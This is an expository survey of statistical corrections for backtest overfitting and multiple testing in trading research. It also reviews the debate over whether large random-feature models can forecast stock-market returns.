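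If every pair of rules has correlation $\rho$, each measured ratio is the sum of a shared part and an independent part, and only the independent part makes one rule look better than another. The expected highest ratio is therefore multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With a correlation of 0.8, the best of our 45 variants has an expected measured Sharpe ratio of 0.45 instead of 1, about the same as the best of four independent rules.

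Nikolopoulos estimates the effective number of trials from the table of correlations $\rho_{ij}$ between the $K$ rules:

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K^2}{\sum_{i,j}\rho_{ij}^2}$$

The formula works well when the rules fall into many tight groups. Nikolopoulos simulated 500 worthless rules in ten groups, perfectly correlated within each group, and picked the rule whose average return was the most standard errors away from zero. The formula gave 10.1 effective trials and predicted that the winner would be 1.95 standard errors from zero. The simulated average was 1.90. But when all 500 rules formed one group with a correlation of 0.8, the formula gave 1.6 effective trials and predicted 1.01 standard errors, while the simulated average was 2.07. For our 45 variants, it gives 1.5 effective trials, but the correct number is about four.

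The error can be much larger for machine learning. In another simulation, Nikolopoulos tried 400 settings of a boosted-tree model on pure noise. The formula gave 2.9 effective trials, yet the best setting's result was on average 2.56 standard errors from zero, about as far as the best of 50 independent rules.

Picking the best of many backtests is more misleading when the rules trade only on strong forecasts. Nikolopoulos took 1,000 sets of forecasts with a correlation of 0.9 and let each rule trade only when its forecast was more than two standard deviations from average. The winner's average distance from zero rose from 1.82 to 2.63 standard errors. Two models' forecasts may be similar on most days but cross the trading threshold on different days.

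### White's Reality Check and Hansen's test

White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, avoids the effective number of trials altogether by resampling the rules' actual returns. The test asks whether the best rule beats a benchmark, such as holding the index, by more than luck would explain:

1. For every rule and every day, subtract the benchmark's result from the rule's. Let $\bar f_k$ be the average difference for rule $k$ over $n$ days.
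2. Record the largest result, $V = \max_k \sqrt{n}\,\bar f_k$.
3. Build an artificial history by drawing blocks of consecutive days at random from the real one. Use the same days for every rule, which preserves the correlations between them.
4. Calculate each rule's average $\bar f_k^*$ in the artificial history, subtract its actual average, and record the largest difference, $V^* = \max_k \sqrt{n}\,(\bar f_k^* - \bar f_k)$. After the subtraction every rule is exactly as good as the benchmark, so $V^*$ is due to luck.
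5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 at least 500 times. The p-value is the share of the $V^*$ that are larger than $V$.

White tried the test on daily returns of the S&P 500. The candidates were all 3,654 regressions that use three out of 29 technical indicators, and the test period was 758 days between June 1991 and May 1994. The best regression had a p-value of 0.107 when treated as the only model tried, and 0.367 when the calculation included all 3,654.

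The test needs the daily results of every rule tried, including the failures, but the researcher can discard each rule's results after using them to update $V$ and the list of $V^*$. White points out that a second team could continue the search from those few hundred numbers without knowing which rules the first team had tried, provided it used the same resampled days and benchmark.

The subtraction in step 4 can make a good rule harder to detect. If a researcher adds a hundred volatile rules that lost a great deal of money, the test treats them as if they were as good as the benchmark, and their large swings raise $V^*$. Peter Hansen's test of superior predictive ability, published in 2005, changes two steps. It divides each rule's average by its standard error, so a volatile rule no longer dominates the maximum. It also keeps a rule's poor average if the rule did clearly worse than the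 benchmark, which with 758 days means worse by about 1.95 standard errors or more. Hansen's test needs the same records as White's.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct for selection and for returns that do not follow a bell curve. Their method needs only a summary of the search. It first calculates the best Sharpe ratio that luck should produce,

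$$SR_0 = \sqrt{V_{SR}}\;E[\max]$$

where $V_{SR}$ is the variance of the measured Sharpe ratios across all the trials. It then compares the winner's ratio with $SR_0$:

$$DSR = \Phi\!\left(\frac{SR - SR_0}{\mathrm{SE}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of the bell curve, and SE is the standard error of a Sharpe ratio, adjusted for lopsided and heavy-tailed returns. To use *deflated_sharpe_ratio*, a function in the Python library fynance, a researcher has to know the winner's Sharpe ratio, its number of returns, their skewness and kurtosis, the number of trials, and the variance across trials.

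Suppose the best of 45 independent variants has a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years of roughly normal returns. For a single rule, the standard error is 0.45, so a ratio of 1.5 would look like overwhelming evidence. If the standard deviation across the 45 ratios is also 0.45, as luck alone would produce, $SR_0$ is 1 and the deflated ratio is 0.87. If it is 0.6, $SR_0$ rises to 1.34 and the deflated ratio falls to 0.64.

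A researcher who requires 0.95 applies a stricter test than one that allows a 5% chance of a false discovery. In this example, the winner would need a Sharpe ratio of 1.74, which the best of 45 worthless rules reaches about 0.2% of the time. A ratio of 1.36 would be enough to keep the chance of a false discovery at 5%. The two thresholds differ because the formula adds the usual margin for error to the expected maximum, although the winning result of a large search varies less than the result of a single rule.

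The weak point of the correction is the variance across trials. If some of that variance comes from real differences between good and bad rules, the correction is too large. A researcher can also lower the variance by adding dozens of near-copies of an average rule. This raises $N$ too, but the expected maximum grows so slowly with $N$ that the correction may still shrink.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

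In *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2013) ask how often the best strategy on one half of the data is a poor choice on the other half. They divide the history into an even number of blocks and choose a winner on each possible half of the blocks in turn. The table shows an example with four strategies and four one-year blocks, with profits in per cent. The strategies have equal volatility, so we can compare their profits directly.

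| Strategy | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | −3 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| C | −2 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| D | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

There are six ways to choose two years out of four:

| Years used to choose | Winner | Winner's rank in the other two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A | 4th |
| 1 and 3 | A | 3rd |
| 1 and 4 | A | 4th |
| 2 and 3 | C | 4th |
| 2 and 4 | B | 2nd |
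| 3 and 4 | B | 2nd |

In four of the six splits, the winner finishes in the bottom half, so the probability of backtest overfitting is 67%. By default, fynance's *pbo* uses 16 blocks, which gives 12,870 splits. The method needs the full return history of every configuration, but it doesn't need a formula for the distribution of returns and works with any performance measure.

The 67% describes the practice of picking the winner from these four strategies. It is not the probability that B, the winner over all four years, is a bad strategy. B made money every year, so that probability could be much lower. If the strategies are independent and worthless, the winner's rank on the other half of the data is random and the figure averages 50%. It will also be near 50% for a family of almost identical rules that all make money, because their ranking is mostly noise. Adding a few dozen hopeless strategies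 lowers the figure, since any reasonable winner will then finish in the top half.

Most splits also use some later years to choose a strategy that is then tested on earlier ones, so the method has the same weakness as ordinary cross-validation when a market changes permanently.

### Trials that nobody recorded

All these corrections fail if the record of trials is incomplete. Bailey and colleagues write that researchers almost never report the number of trials, and they compare hiding it to an old fraud, which White also describes. A swindler writes to 10,240 people, telling half of them that the market will rise next month and the other half that it will fall. Each month he writes again only to those who received the correct forecast, and splits them in the same way. After ten months, ten people have seen ten correct forecasts in a row. Every forecast they received was made in advance, so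 even a live record can mislead someone who does not know how many other records exist.

Much unrecorded searching is done in good faith. In *How should you discount your backtest PnL?*, Rej, Seager and Bouchaud (2019), of Capital Fund Management in Paris, describe how it happens at an investment firm. A researcher has a sound strategy, but its backtest falls short of the Sharpe ratio the investment committee requires. The researcher replaces a filter or drops an asset class, always with a sensible reason, keeps the changes that help, and stops when the backtest passes.

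In their model, each tweak reverses the sign of a small fraction $f$ of the strategy's profits, chosen at random, and so makes the true strategy slightly worse. With a required Sharpe ratio of 0.7, a true ratio between 0.3 and 0.5, and $f$ of about 0.05, the average backtest shows about twice the ratio that the strategy will deliver. More data does not remove the exaggeration. As the history grows, it tends towards the required ratio divided by the product of $(1-2f)$ and the true ratio, which is 1.9 for a true ratio of 0.4. Rej and colleagues note that a discount factor of two seems to be the industry standard. But their model assumes that the original strategy works, and a worthless strategy would still look profitable after its Sharpe ratio was halved.

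Other people's trials are even harder to count. Sullivan, Timmermann and White (1998), in *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap*, point out that investors have experimented with chart-based rules for a century, remembering those that worked and forgetting the rest. Even a careful researcher who tests only a few well-known rules is therefore testing the winners of a very large search. William Brock, Josef Lakonishok and Blake LeBaron had earlier tested 26 such rules on the Dow Jones Industrial Average from 1897 to 1986, and all 26 beat holding cash.

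Sullivan and colleagues tried to reconstruct the search by compiling 7,846 versions of rules that investors had used during much of the period. They applied White's test to all of them together. Even so, the best rules beat the benchmark in 1897–1986 by more than luck would explain. In the following ten years, the p-value for the best rule was nearly 12%. The rules also showed no reliable profit from 1984 onward on S&P 500 futures, which are cheap to trade. The early success may therefore have been real and then disappeared, or it may have depended on trades that were too expensive to make. Ten years is a short test, with a standard error of 0.32 for a Sharpe ratio. The reconstruction was also incomplete, because the list left out any rule that relied on a chartist's judgement.

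Even a rough guess at the number of trials is useful, because the highest ratio expected from luck grows slowly as trials are added. Over five years of data, ten times as many independent trials would raise it from 1 to 1.35, and a hundred times as many would raise it to 1.64. Raising it to 2 would take more than 100,000 trials of worthless strategies. A ratio of 2 would therefore have been conclusive when a person ran the backtests by hand, but it isn't when a computer can run 100,000 of them overnight.

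### Nikolopoulos's audit

If a program does the searching, nobody has to count the trials. One can run the whole program again on artificial data in which returns are unpredictable and see what it finds. This is the idea behind Nikolopoulos's audit, published in April 2026. The artificial data come in five kinds:

- pure noise;
- calm and volatile regimes;
- volatility that clusters from day to day;
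- shares driven by a common factor that earns nothing on average;
- prices that bounce between buyers' and sellers' quotes.

In each case, the program chooses its best rule on one part of the data and tests it on a later part. The program fails the audit if it finds profits in the later part too often. If it passes, the auditor runs it on real data, measures how much the best rule's result shrinks between the two parts, and compares that drop with the drops on artificial data.

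The main simulation shows the effect of searching among many rules when nothing else is wrong with the test. Nikolopoulos generated 1,000 samples of noise, each 2,520 days long, and simulated a researcher choosing among different numbers of independent rules. The distances in the table are in standard errors, and a result counts as significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero in either direction.

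| Rules tried | Winner's average distance from zero when chosen | Share of winners that look significant | Same rule's average distance on later data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 5.3% | 0.77 |
| 10 | 1.90 | 40.2% | 0.81 |
| 50 | 2.52 | 92.3% | 0.82 |
| 100 | 2.79 | 99.9% | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 3.48 | 100% | 0.80 |

The last column stays near 0.80, the average size of a single random draw, no matter how many rules the researcher tries. A later test removes the selection bias if the researcher uses it only once.

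For each kind of artificial data, Nikolopoulos sets the cutoff for failing a program at a high percentile of the audited program's own results. A program with a bad leak would produce high results every time, which would raise its own cutoff and could let it pass. An auditor can avoid this by taking the cutoff from a simple program known to be clean.

The three case studies on real data gave mixed results. After 2015, a deep-learning model that traded a fund tracking the S&P 500 beat buying and holding by 0.39% a year, before costs, with a p-value of 0.93. It traded on 89% of volatile days and 69% of calm ones. It also traded more in volatile periods on artificial data with clustered volatility and nothing to predict, so its activity was not evidence that it had found anything.

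The second model ranked 25 portfolios of American shares from 1991 to 2025. Its profit was 3.2 standard errors above zero, and 2.7 after allowing for exposure to the market, to small companies and to cheap ones. The third model forecast volatility. Its R² was 0.212 in shuffled cross-validation and 0.211 in a walk-forward test. The first model had no edge to explain and the other two showed no artefact, although the paper's abstract says the case studies confirm that many apparent findings are artefacts of method.

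The audit also covers only what the program does. If someone chose the predictors because they remembered which ones had worked since 2000, running the program on artificial data will not repeat that choice. Nikolopoulos also warns that researchers could tune their programs to pass, and suggests that the auditor keep the settings of the final artificial data secret.

### Registering rules before their returns arrive

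Automated research agents make the counting problem worse because they constantly propose new rules, drop the weak ones and keep checking the rest. *Can We Stop the Backtest Yet?* (Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol for such agents, called Promote. All six authors work at the firm Ai For Alpha.

Under the protocol, the agent may use old data in any way it likes to invent a rule, but only returns that arrive after registration count as evidence:

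1. The agent freezes the rule's code, data, costs and position sizes, and the system stores a cryptographic fingerprint of them.
2. The system gives the rule a share $\pi$ of a fixed error budget. The shares of all rules ever registered can add up to at most one. Dropping a rule earns no refund, and a modified rule counts as a new one.
3. Each day, the system turns the rule's return after costs into a score $Y$ between −1 and 1 and updates the evidence.
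4. If the evidence reaches a threshold, the system promotes the rule, which may trade from the next session onward.

The evidence works like a gambler's stake. It starts at 1, and every day the system bets a fraction $\lambda$ of it that the score $Y$ will be positive, which multiplies the stake by $1 + \lambda Y$. The protocol averages five such stakes, each with a different value of $\lambda$ fixed in advance. If the rule's expected score is never positive, the stake cannot grow on average. Ville's theorem then implies that the chance of it *ever* reaching $1/u$ is at most $u$, and this bound holds even if the agent checks the stake every day.

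For a total error rate of 5%, the threshold for a rule with share $\pi$ is $1/(0.05\,\pi)$. A worthless rule reaches its threshold with a probability of at most $0.05\,\pi$. Because the shares add up to at most one, the chance of promoting at least one worthless rule is at most 5%, however similar the rules are. With 24 rules and equal shares, the threshold is 480.

Benhamou and colleagues tested this on eight calendar rules, such as holding shares around the turn of the month. They applied each rule to three groups of assets, making 24 rules in all, from January 2015 to May 2026. They then made 3,000 artificial histories in which no rule had an edge by reversing the sign of all 24 rules' returns together on randomly chosen days. Repeated ordinary tests at the 5% level promoted at least one worthless rule in 94.5% of these histories, compared with 0.0% under the protocol.

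This comparison makes the protocol look somewhat better than it should. The artificial histories included trading costs, so the worthless rules lost money on average and were easier to reject. Even with a threshold of 20 for every rule and no shared budget, the rate was only 0.7%. A second experiment used scores that averaged exactly zero and an agent that registered whichever rules had done best lately. The rates were then 93.1% for repeated ordinary tests, 18.4% for a threshold of 20 without the shared budget, and 1.8% for the protocol, so the shared budget did lower the rate.

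This makes the protocol slower to detect a real edge. Benhamou and colleagues added such an edge to one rule, and the next table shows how often the protocol detected it within the test's 2,868 trading days.

| Edge per year before costs | Detected | Median trading days until detection, when detected |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8% | 0% | – |
| 9.6% | 7.7% | 2,568 |
| 14.4% | 70.1% | 2,327 |
| 19.2% | 99.3% | 1,743 |
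| 28.8% | 100% | 1,049 |

An edge of 14.4% a year is large by most investors' standards, but the protocol misses it in three histories out of ten and typically takes more than nine years to detect it in the rest. Repeated ordinary tests detect it after a median of 125 days, but they also falsely detect an edge in 23% of histories where the same rule has none.

In a pseudo-out-of-sample replay of the actual returns, the protocol promoted none of the 24 rules, and the highest stake was 1.93. Only two of the rules made money on average after costs, so there were few rules worth promoting. Repeated ordinary tests promoted one rule in January 2016, a reversed version of the January effect in industry portfolios, which lost 0.9% a year over the whole test period.

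When the protocol uses only new returns, the agent cannot run unrecorded trials because it must register every rule it tests. Other researchers' unrecorded searches of old data do not bias the result because those data do not count. But the protocol does not help an investor who chooses among firms. If 100 firms with only worthless rules each ran it at its full 5% error rate, about five would have a promoted rule to advertise.

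Promotion shows only that a rule had an edge at some time after registration. A rule that built up its stake in the first six years may have stopped working in the seventh, and the stake will be slow to show this because it includes all the earlier gains. Benhamou and colleagues therefore suggest that permission to trade expire and that each renewal start a new test with its own share of the budget. Under one schedule they give, the threshold for each of 24 rules would be about 790 at first, 3,160 for the first renewal and 7,100 for the second.

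## Forecasting experiments on historical stock returns

Economists have tested forecasts of stock returns on American data going back to 1871. Most forecasts of the whole market did worse than a simple average of past returns. Models that rank thousands of shares against one another have done much better, although a good part of their profit comes from shares that are expensive to trade. More recently, economists have disputed whether a model with thousands of parameters can forecast the market from twelve months of data.

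### Forecasting the whole market

In *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, Welch and Goyal (2007) tested 17 variables that other economists had proposed as predictors of the equity premium, the return on the S&P 500 minus the Treasury bill rate. Each year they fitted a regression to all the data up to that point and used it to forecast the next year's premium. They compared this forecast with the average premium up to the same date. Forecasts started 20 years after a predictor's data began, and the data ended in 2005.

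The table shows yearly results for some of the predictors. The figures are R² in per cent, adjusted for the number of coefficients.

| Predictor | In-sample | Out-of-sample, all years | Out-of-sample, 1976–2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividends / price | 0.5 | −2.1 | −15.1 |
| Earnings / price | 1.1 | −1.8 | −6.0 |
| Book value / market value | 3.2 | −1.7 | −29.3 |
| Investment / capital | 6.6 | −1.8 | −18.0 |
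| Net share issuance | 8.2 | −5.1 | −8.6 |
| Equity share of new financing | 9.2 | 2.0 | −15.3 |
| Regression on nearly all predictors | 13.8 | −139.0 | – |

Only one of the 17 variables, the equity share of new financing, beat the historical average by a statistically significant margin, and it failed over the last thirty years. Several others owed much of their earlier success to the oil shock of 1973–1975.

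The regression on nearly all the predictors had one of the best in-sample fits and by far the worst forecasts. Estimating a slope from $T$ observations adds about $\sigma^2/T$ to the expected squared error of a forecast, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. With 20 years of annual data, a predictor with a true R² of 4% should forecast worse than the historical average, because estimation error lowers the out-of-sample R² by about 5 percentage points. With a dozen predictors, the reduction is at least 60 points.

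In *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024) repeated the exercise with data to the end of 2021 and added 29 variables from 26 papers published after the first study. More than a third of the new variables were no longer significant even in-sample, and half of the rest forecast poorly out-of-sample. A few still did reasonably well on both tests.

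Welch, Goyal and Zafirov's earlier draft, *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, tabulates results for individual variables, some over two sample periods. The out-of-sample R² is positive in 16 of the table's 54 rows. In seven of those, the variable is also significant in-sample at the 10% level, and these seven rows cover only five variables. One is investment relative to capital, with an out-of-sample R² of 2.3% for quarterly returns. Another is a measure of companies' accruals, the part of profits not yet received in cash, with 12% to 17% for yearly returns. An investor who now picks these five is choosing the winners among 46 candidates, so these variables will probably perform worse in the future.

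### What a small R² is worth

John Campbell and Samuel Thompson replied to Welch and Goyal in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample* (2008). They argued that no sensible investor would use the regressions without restrictions. For example, if high dividends should predict high returns in theory, an investor would ignore a negative estimated slope. The investor would also replace a forecast of a negative equity premium with zero. With these restrictions, many of the predictors beat the historical average. The improvement was small, but they showed that even a small R² can be valuable.

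Let the market's excess return next month be $\mu + x + \varepsilon$, where $\mu$ is the long-run average, $x$ is the part that the predictor forecasts, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. An investor who weighs expected return against variance invests in proportion to the forecast $\mu + x$. In a given month the squared Sharpe ratio of that investment is $(\mu+x)^2/\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)$. Its average over all months is

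$$S_*^2 = \frac{S^2 + R^2}{1 - R^2}$$

where $S$ is the monthly Sharpe ratio of simply holding the market.

Suppose the market has a yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.4, so that $S^2$ is 0.0133 per month, and a predictor has a monthly R² of 0.5%. Then $S_*^2$ is 0.0184, which corresponds to a yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.47. With the same risk aversion, the investor's average excess return rises by 38%. The gain is large for such a small R² because the market's squared Sharpe ratio is also small.

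The formula assumes that the investor knows the true relation and trades without cost. The position has to vary, with a standard deviation of about 60% of its average size.

Such a predictor is also very hard to confirm. The gain in the squared Sharpe ratio is about 0.06 a year, and by the formula in the second section, detecting it reliably would take about 130 years of data. A useful predictor of the whole market could therefore fail most of the tests that the available history allows, so Welch and Goyal's failure to find robust predictors is compatible with Campbell and Thompson's claim that weak ones are worth having.

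### Forecasts across many shares

A model that compares shares with one another can make far more independent bets. The best-known test is *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (2020), by Shihao Gu, Bryan Kelly and Dacheng Xiu. They used monthly returns on nearly 30,000 American shares from 1957 to 2016 and more than 900 predictors built from 94 company characteristics, eight economic variables and industry codes. They trained the first models on data from 1957–1974, chose the settings using the following twelve years, and tested the forecasts on 1987–2016, refitting the models every year.

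An ordinary regression on all the predictors had an out-of-sample R² of −3.46% for monthly returns, and a regression on three well-known characteristics had 0.16%. Tree-based models reached about 0.34%, and the best neural network reached 0.40%. The benchmark was a forecast of zero because, as Capponi and colleagues explain, a single share's average past return is so noisy that it is often a worse forecast than zero. Gu and colleagues report that every method's R² would have been about three percentage points higher with the historical average as the benchmark, so there is little point in comparing R² values from studies that used different benchmarks.

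Each model's portfolio held the tenth of shares with the highest forecasts and shorted the tenth with the lowest, with more weight on larger companies. The best neural network's portfolio had a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.35, compared with 0.61 for the three-characteristic regression. Making 38 independent bets a month, each with an R² of 0.4%, would give the same Sharpe ratio as the network's portfolio.

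Luck alone is not a plausible explanation for a Sharpe ratio of 1.35 over thirty years. The standard error over that period is about 0.18, so 1.35 is more than seven standard errors from zero. Even the best of 100,000 independent worthless strategies would reach only about 0.8 on average.

Hindsight may explain some of the result, because the 94 characteristics came from published research, much of which appeared during the test period.

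Trading costs are the other main reason for doubt. When Gu and colleagues gave every share equal weight, the Sharpe ratio rose to 2.45, so the forecasts worked best among small companies, whose shares are usually the most expensive to trade. The portfolio with a ratio of 1.35 earned about 2.3% a month, with monthly volatility of 5.8%. Trading costs of 0.6 percentage points a month would reduce its Sharpe ratio to about 1.

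Doron Avramov, Si Cheng and Lior Metzker found in *Machine Learning vs. Economic Restrictions* (2023) that excluding very small companies, financially distressed companies or periods of high market volatility considerably reduced the profits from deep-learning forecasts. Reasonable trading costs reduced them further. Some profit remained, including in recent years and on the shares bought based on the forecasts.

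Jensen, Kelly and colleagues, in *Machine Learning and the Implementable Efficient Frontier*, traced part of the problem to how researchers train the models. A model that minimises forecast errors but ignores trading costs relies heavily on short-lived patterns in the shares of small companies, and its returns after costs are poor. Jensen and colleagues got better results by training the model to choose positions that maximise returns after costs.

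### Twelve thousand parameters and twelve months

The neural networks of Gu and colleagues had more than 30,000 parameters, according to *The Virtue of Complexity* (Kelly, Malamud and Zhou, 2022), but they were also trained on a huge number of monthly share returns. *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (Kelly, Malamud and Zhou, 2024) applied the same idea to the American market as a whole, which has only one return a month.

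They started with 14 predictors from Welch and Goyal's list and added last month's return as a fifteenth. To make a new variable, they multiplied each predictor by a random number, added up the results, and took the sine or cosine of a multiple of the sum. Repeating this with new random numbers gave up to 12,000 variables, called random Fourier features. A linear regression on these features can approximate almost any smooth relation between the 15 predictors and returns.

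With 12,000 coefficients and twelve monthly returns, infinitely many regressions fit the training data perfectly. The "ridgeless" regression is the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. A ridge regression adds a penalty $z$ on large coefficients, so it no longer fits the data perfectly. Either way, the size of the forecast determines how much to invest in the market next month.

Kelly and colleagues found that the out-of-sample R² and Sharpe ratio generally rose with the number of features, even with very little penalty. Their theory is that nobody knows the true relation, so a small model is always wrong in some way and a larger one can come closer to the truth. According to lecture slides from Seoul National University, *Virtue of Complexity* (2025), the Sharpe ratio in this theory tends to rise with complexity if the model leaves out part of the true relation, and to fall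 if it does not.

The finding drew a quick response. Brown (2025), in *Wall Street Is Too Complex to Be Left to Humans*, counted at least six papers that challenged it.

A rising R² is weak evidence, because it can appear when there is nothing to predict. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, work through the case in which no feature has any relation to returns. If there are $c$ times as many features as observations, with $c$ above one, and the features are uncorrelated and equally variable, the ridgeless model's expected squared error exceeds the unavoidable noise by

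$$\frac{\sigma^2}{c - 1}$$

The excess is ten times the noise variance at $c = 1.1$, a ninth of it at $c = 10$ and a thousandth at $c = 1{,}000$. Larger models forecast better because their useless coefficients become smaller, and their forecasts approach the average return in the training data. This explains the rising R² but not the positive Sharpe ratio, which must come from some pattern in the returns.

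### The momentum explanation

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, identifies the pattern. Whenever a regression has more predictors than observations, its forecast is a weighted sum of the returns in the training window:

$$\hat r_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{12} w_k\, r_{t-k+1}$$

The weights $w_k$ depend only on the predictors. A past return gets a large weight if the predictor values before it were similar to today's. With very many features, the similarity of two months is close to $e^{-2d^2}$, where $d$ is the distance between their 15 predictor values. The similarity is about 0.61 at a distance of 0.5, 0.14 at a distance of 1 and almost zero at a distance of 2.

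The model forecasts by averaging past returns, with more weight on those that followed months resembling the present. This would be a sensible way to learn from a century of data, but the training window is only twelve months. Dividend yields and interest rates change slowly, so the most similar month in the window is nearly always the latest one. The forecast is therefore an average of the last year's returns weighted toward recent months, and trading on it amounts to a momentum strategy, which buys after recent gains. When the predictors fluctuate more, months become less alike and all the weights shrink, so the strategy also invests less in volatile times.

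Kelly and colleagues observed that the model reduced its investment before recessions, and they interpreted this as learned behavior. Nagel argues that the position shrinks because the predictors become more volatile, and that it would shrink even if volatility had no relation to later returns.

To check this, Nagel built a momentum rule without fitting it to data. The rule gives last month's return a weight of 12/78, the month before 11/78, and so on down to 1/78, then divides the total by the average variance of the predictors. Nagel compared it with the 12,000-feature model on the actual data and on two altered versions. In one, random sign changes destroyed most of the predictors' information but kept their persistence and changing volatility. In the other, Nagel added noise to the returns so that gains tended to be followed by losses.

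The table gives yearly information ratios. An information ratio is the Sharpe ratio of the part of a strategy's return that market exposure does not explain.

| Data | 12,000 features | Simple momentum rule |
|---|---|---|
| Actual data | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Scrambled predictors | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Returns that tend to reverse | −0.19 | −0.43 |

Scrambling the predictors made almost no difference to the model. On data where returns reversed, it kept buying after gains and lost money. When Nagel controlled for exposure to the simple rule as well as to the market, the model's extra return on the actual data fell by about two thirds and was no longer significant.

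The test with scrambled predictors is more convincing than the reversal test. In the reversal test, the added noise was almost twice as volatile as the market, and the loss was not quite significant at the 5% level ($t = -1.8$). The correlations between successive returns were only about −0.1, which no method could detect in twelve observations. The reversal test therefore confirms that a twelve-month window is too short to reveal such a pattern, but it does not show what a large model could learn from several decades.

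### The missing constant

A regression normally includes a constant term, which lets it forecast the average return when the predictors contain no useful information. Kelly and colleagues left it out, and Guo and colleagues argue that the features took its place. Many features barely change over twelve months, so they can act as a constant and let the regression reproduce the average return of the past year.

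Centring the features (subtracting each one's average over the training window) removes this substitute. The table gives yearly Sharpe ratios for the different versions, using the penalty that produced the highest Sharpe ratio in the original study.

| Strategy | 1931–1974 | 1975–2020 | 1931–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the market | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Investing in proportion to the last 12 months' average return | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
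| 12,000 features, no constant (original version) | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| 12,000 features with a constant | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 12,000 centred features, no constant | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

With a constant, the model's returns had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the twelve-month average, and its squared errors were no smaller. Guo and colleagues also replaced the features with blocks from other, randomly chosen periods. The Sharpe ratio averaged 0.43, the same as with the real features and a penalty chosen by cross-validation.

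The penalty in the table was chosen with hindsight. When Guo and colleagues instead selected it each month from the training data alone, the original version's Sharpe ratio fell from 0.46 to 0.35.

The "historical average" in this study is the average return over the past twelve months, whereas Welch and Goyal used all the data up to each date. If returns were unpredictable, the squared errors of a twelve-month average would be about 8% larger than those of the true mean, so it is an easy benchmark to beat on accuracy. It is also a momentum rule, and before 1975 it earned a significant return beyond its exposure to the market ($t = 3.0$). The study's results are therefore consistent with Nagel's view that the performance came from past returns, and the remaining disagreement is mainly over whether the adjustment for volatility matters. The study does not show that timing the market was impossible.

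### Kelly and Malamud's reply

Kelly and Malamud (2025) maintain in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* that the challenges "have little bearing" on the original theory or findings. Kelly also works for AQR, which manages money with quantitative models.

They defend leaving out the constant by saying that the average monthly return, 0.7%, is close to zero. Guo and colleagues reply that the regressions used returns divided by their recent volatility. On that scale the average is 0.16, five standard errors from zero.

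Another dispute is about how to average over the random numbers used to build the models. Each new set of random numbers gives a slightly different model, and Kelly and colleagues calculated a Sharpe ratio for each of 1,000 sets, then averaged the ratios. Daniel Buncic averaged the forecasts before calculating the ratio and found that performance no longer rose with the number of features. Kelly and Malamud reply that averaging a thousand small models produces a large one, so Buncic's small models were complex too. This is a fair criticism of Buncic's comparison, but it doesn't apply to Nagel's, because the order of averaging makes little difference with 12,000 features.

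Kelly and Malamud also ran a placebo test in which they replaced the predictors with equally persistent artificial ones, and the strategy stopped working. Nagel points out that the artificial predictors had constant volatility, so the placebo removed the timing of volatility along with the information. Nagel's own scrambled predictors kept the changes in volatility, and the strategy still worked.

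Kelly and Malamud's best objection is that nobody had proposed Nagel's momentum rule before the large model appeared. According to Guo and colleagues, they call the rule an after-the-fact distillation of the model's results. The rule's higher information ratio is therefore not evidence that an investor in 1930 should have preferred it. But the objection does not show that the model discovered the rule in the data, because the model would have built much the same rule from any twelve months of persistent predictors, whatever the returns had been.

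### What the record leaves undecided

There is strong evidence that the model does not learn a relation between predictors and returns from twelve months of data. The evidence on whether the resulting momentum strategy still works is much weaker. Almost all the gains came before the 1970s, but even if the true information ratio were 0.26 throughout, 46 years of data would produce a significant result only about four times in ten. The original version's $t$-statistic for 1975–2020 was about 1.3, which is consistent both with the effect continuing at full strength and with it having disappeared.

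The American record also contains too few observations to establish whether large models are better in general. Nagel accepts that there are good reasons to use many predictors if the model shrinks their coefficients suitably. A longer training window would add observations but also include more outdated data, a trade-off that Capponi and colleagues describe.

For exchange rates, the verdict on the method depends heavily on the benchmark. Kılıç (2026), in *Virtue or Mirage*, applied the same method to eight currencies against the dollar. With short training windows, it did far better than ordinary regression, which overfits badly when data are scarce. Kılıç still treats the method as a failure to be explained, because exchange-rate forecasts must also beat the assumption that the rate will not change.

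The case for large models is stronger when they compare many shares. Nagel notes that a similar method for building portfolios of individual shares does better with 360 months of training data than with twelve, as one would expect if it were extracting lasting information. Afsharhajari and Li (2026), in *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity*, applied this approach to 432 million candidate factors, each a portfolio of shares based on some random combination of company characteristics. A version that invested in all of them reached a Sharpe ratio of 3.53, while one that selected at most 180 reached 3.59. With fewer candidates, the version that used them all had done better. A very large set of candidates may therefore be useful even if the best final model is small, though a gap of 0.06 is too small to show which version an investor should prefer.

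### What a win on withheld history proves

*In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability* (Atsushi Inoue and Lutz Kilian, 2005) concludes that in-sample tests usually deserve more trust than out-of-sample tests, which many economists regard as stricter. Withholding data doesn't protect against false patterns if the researcher's search includes the withheld data, and it makes real patterns harder to find. For example, if a test on 80 years of data has an 80% chance of detecting an effect, testing on only the last 40 years lowers that chance to about 51%.

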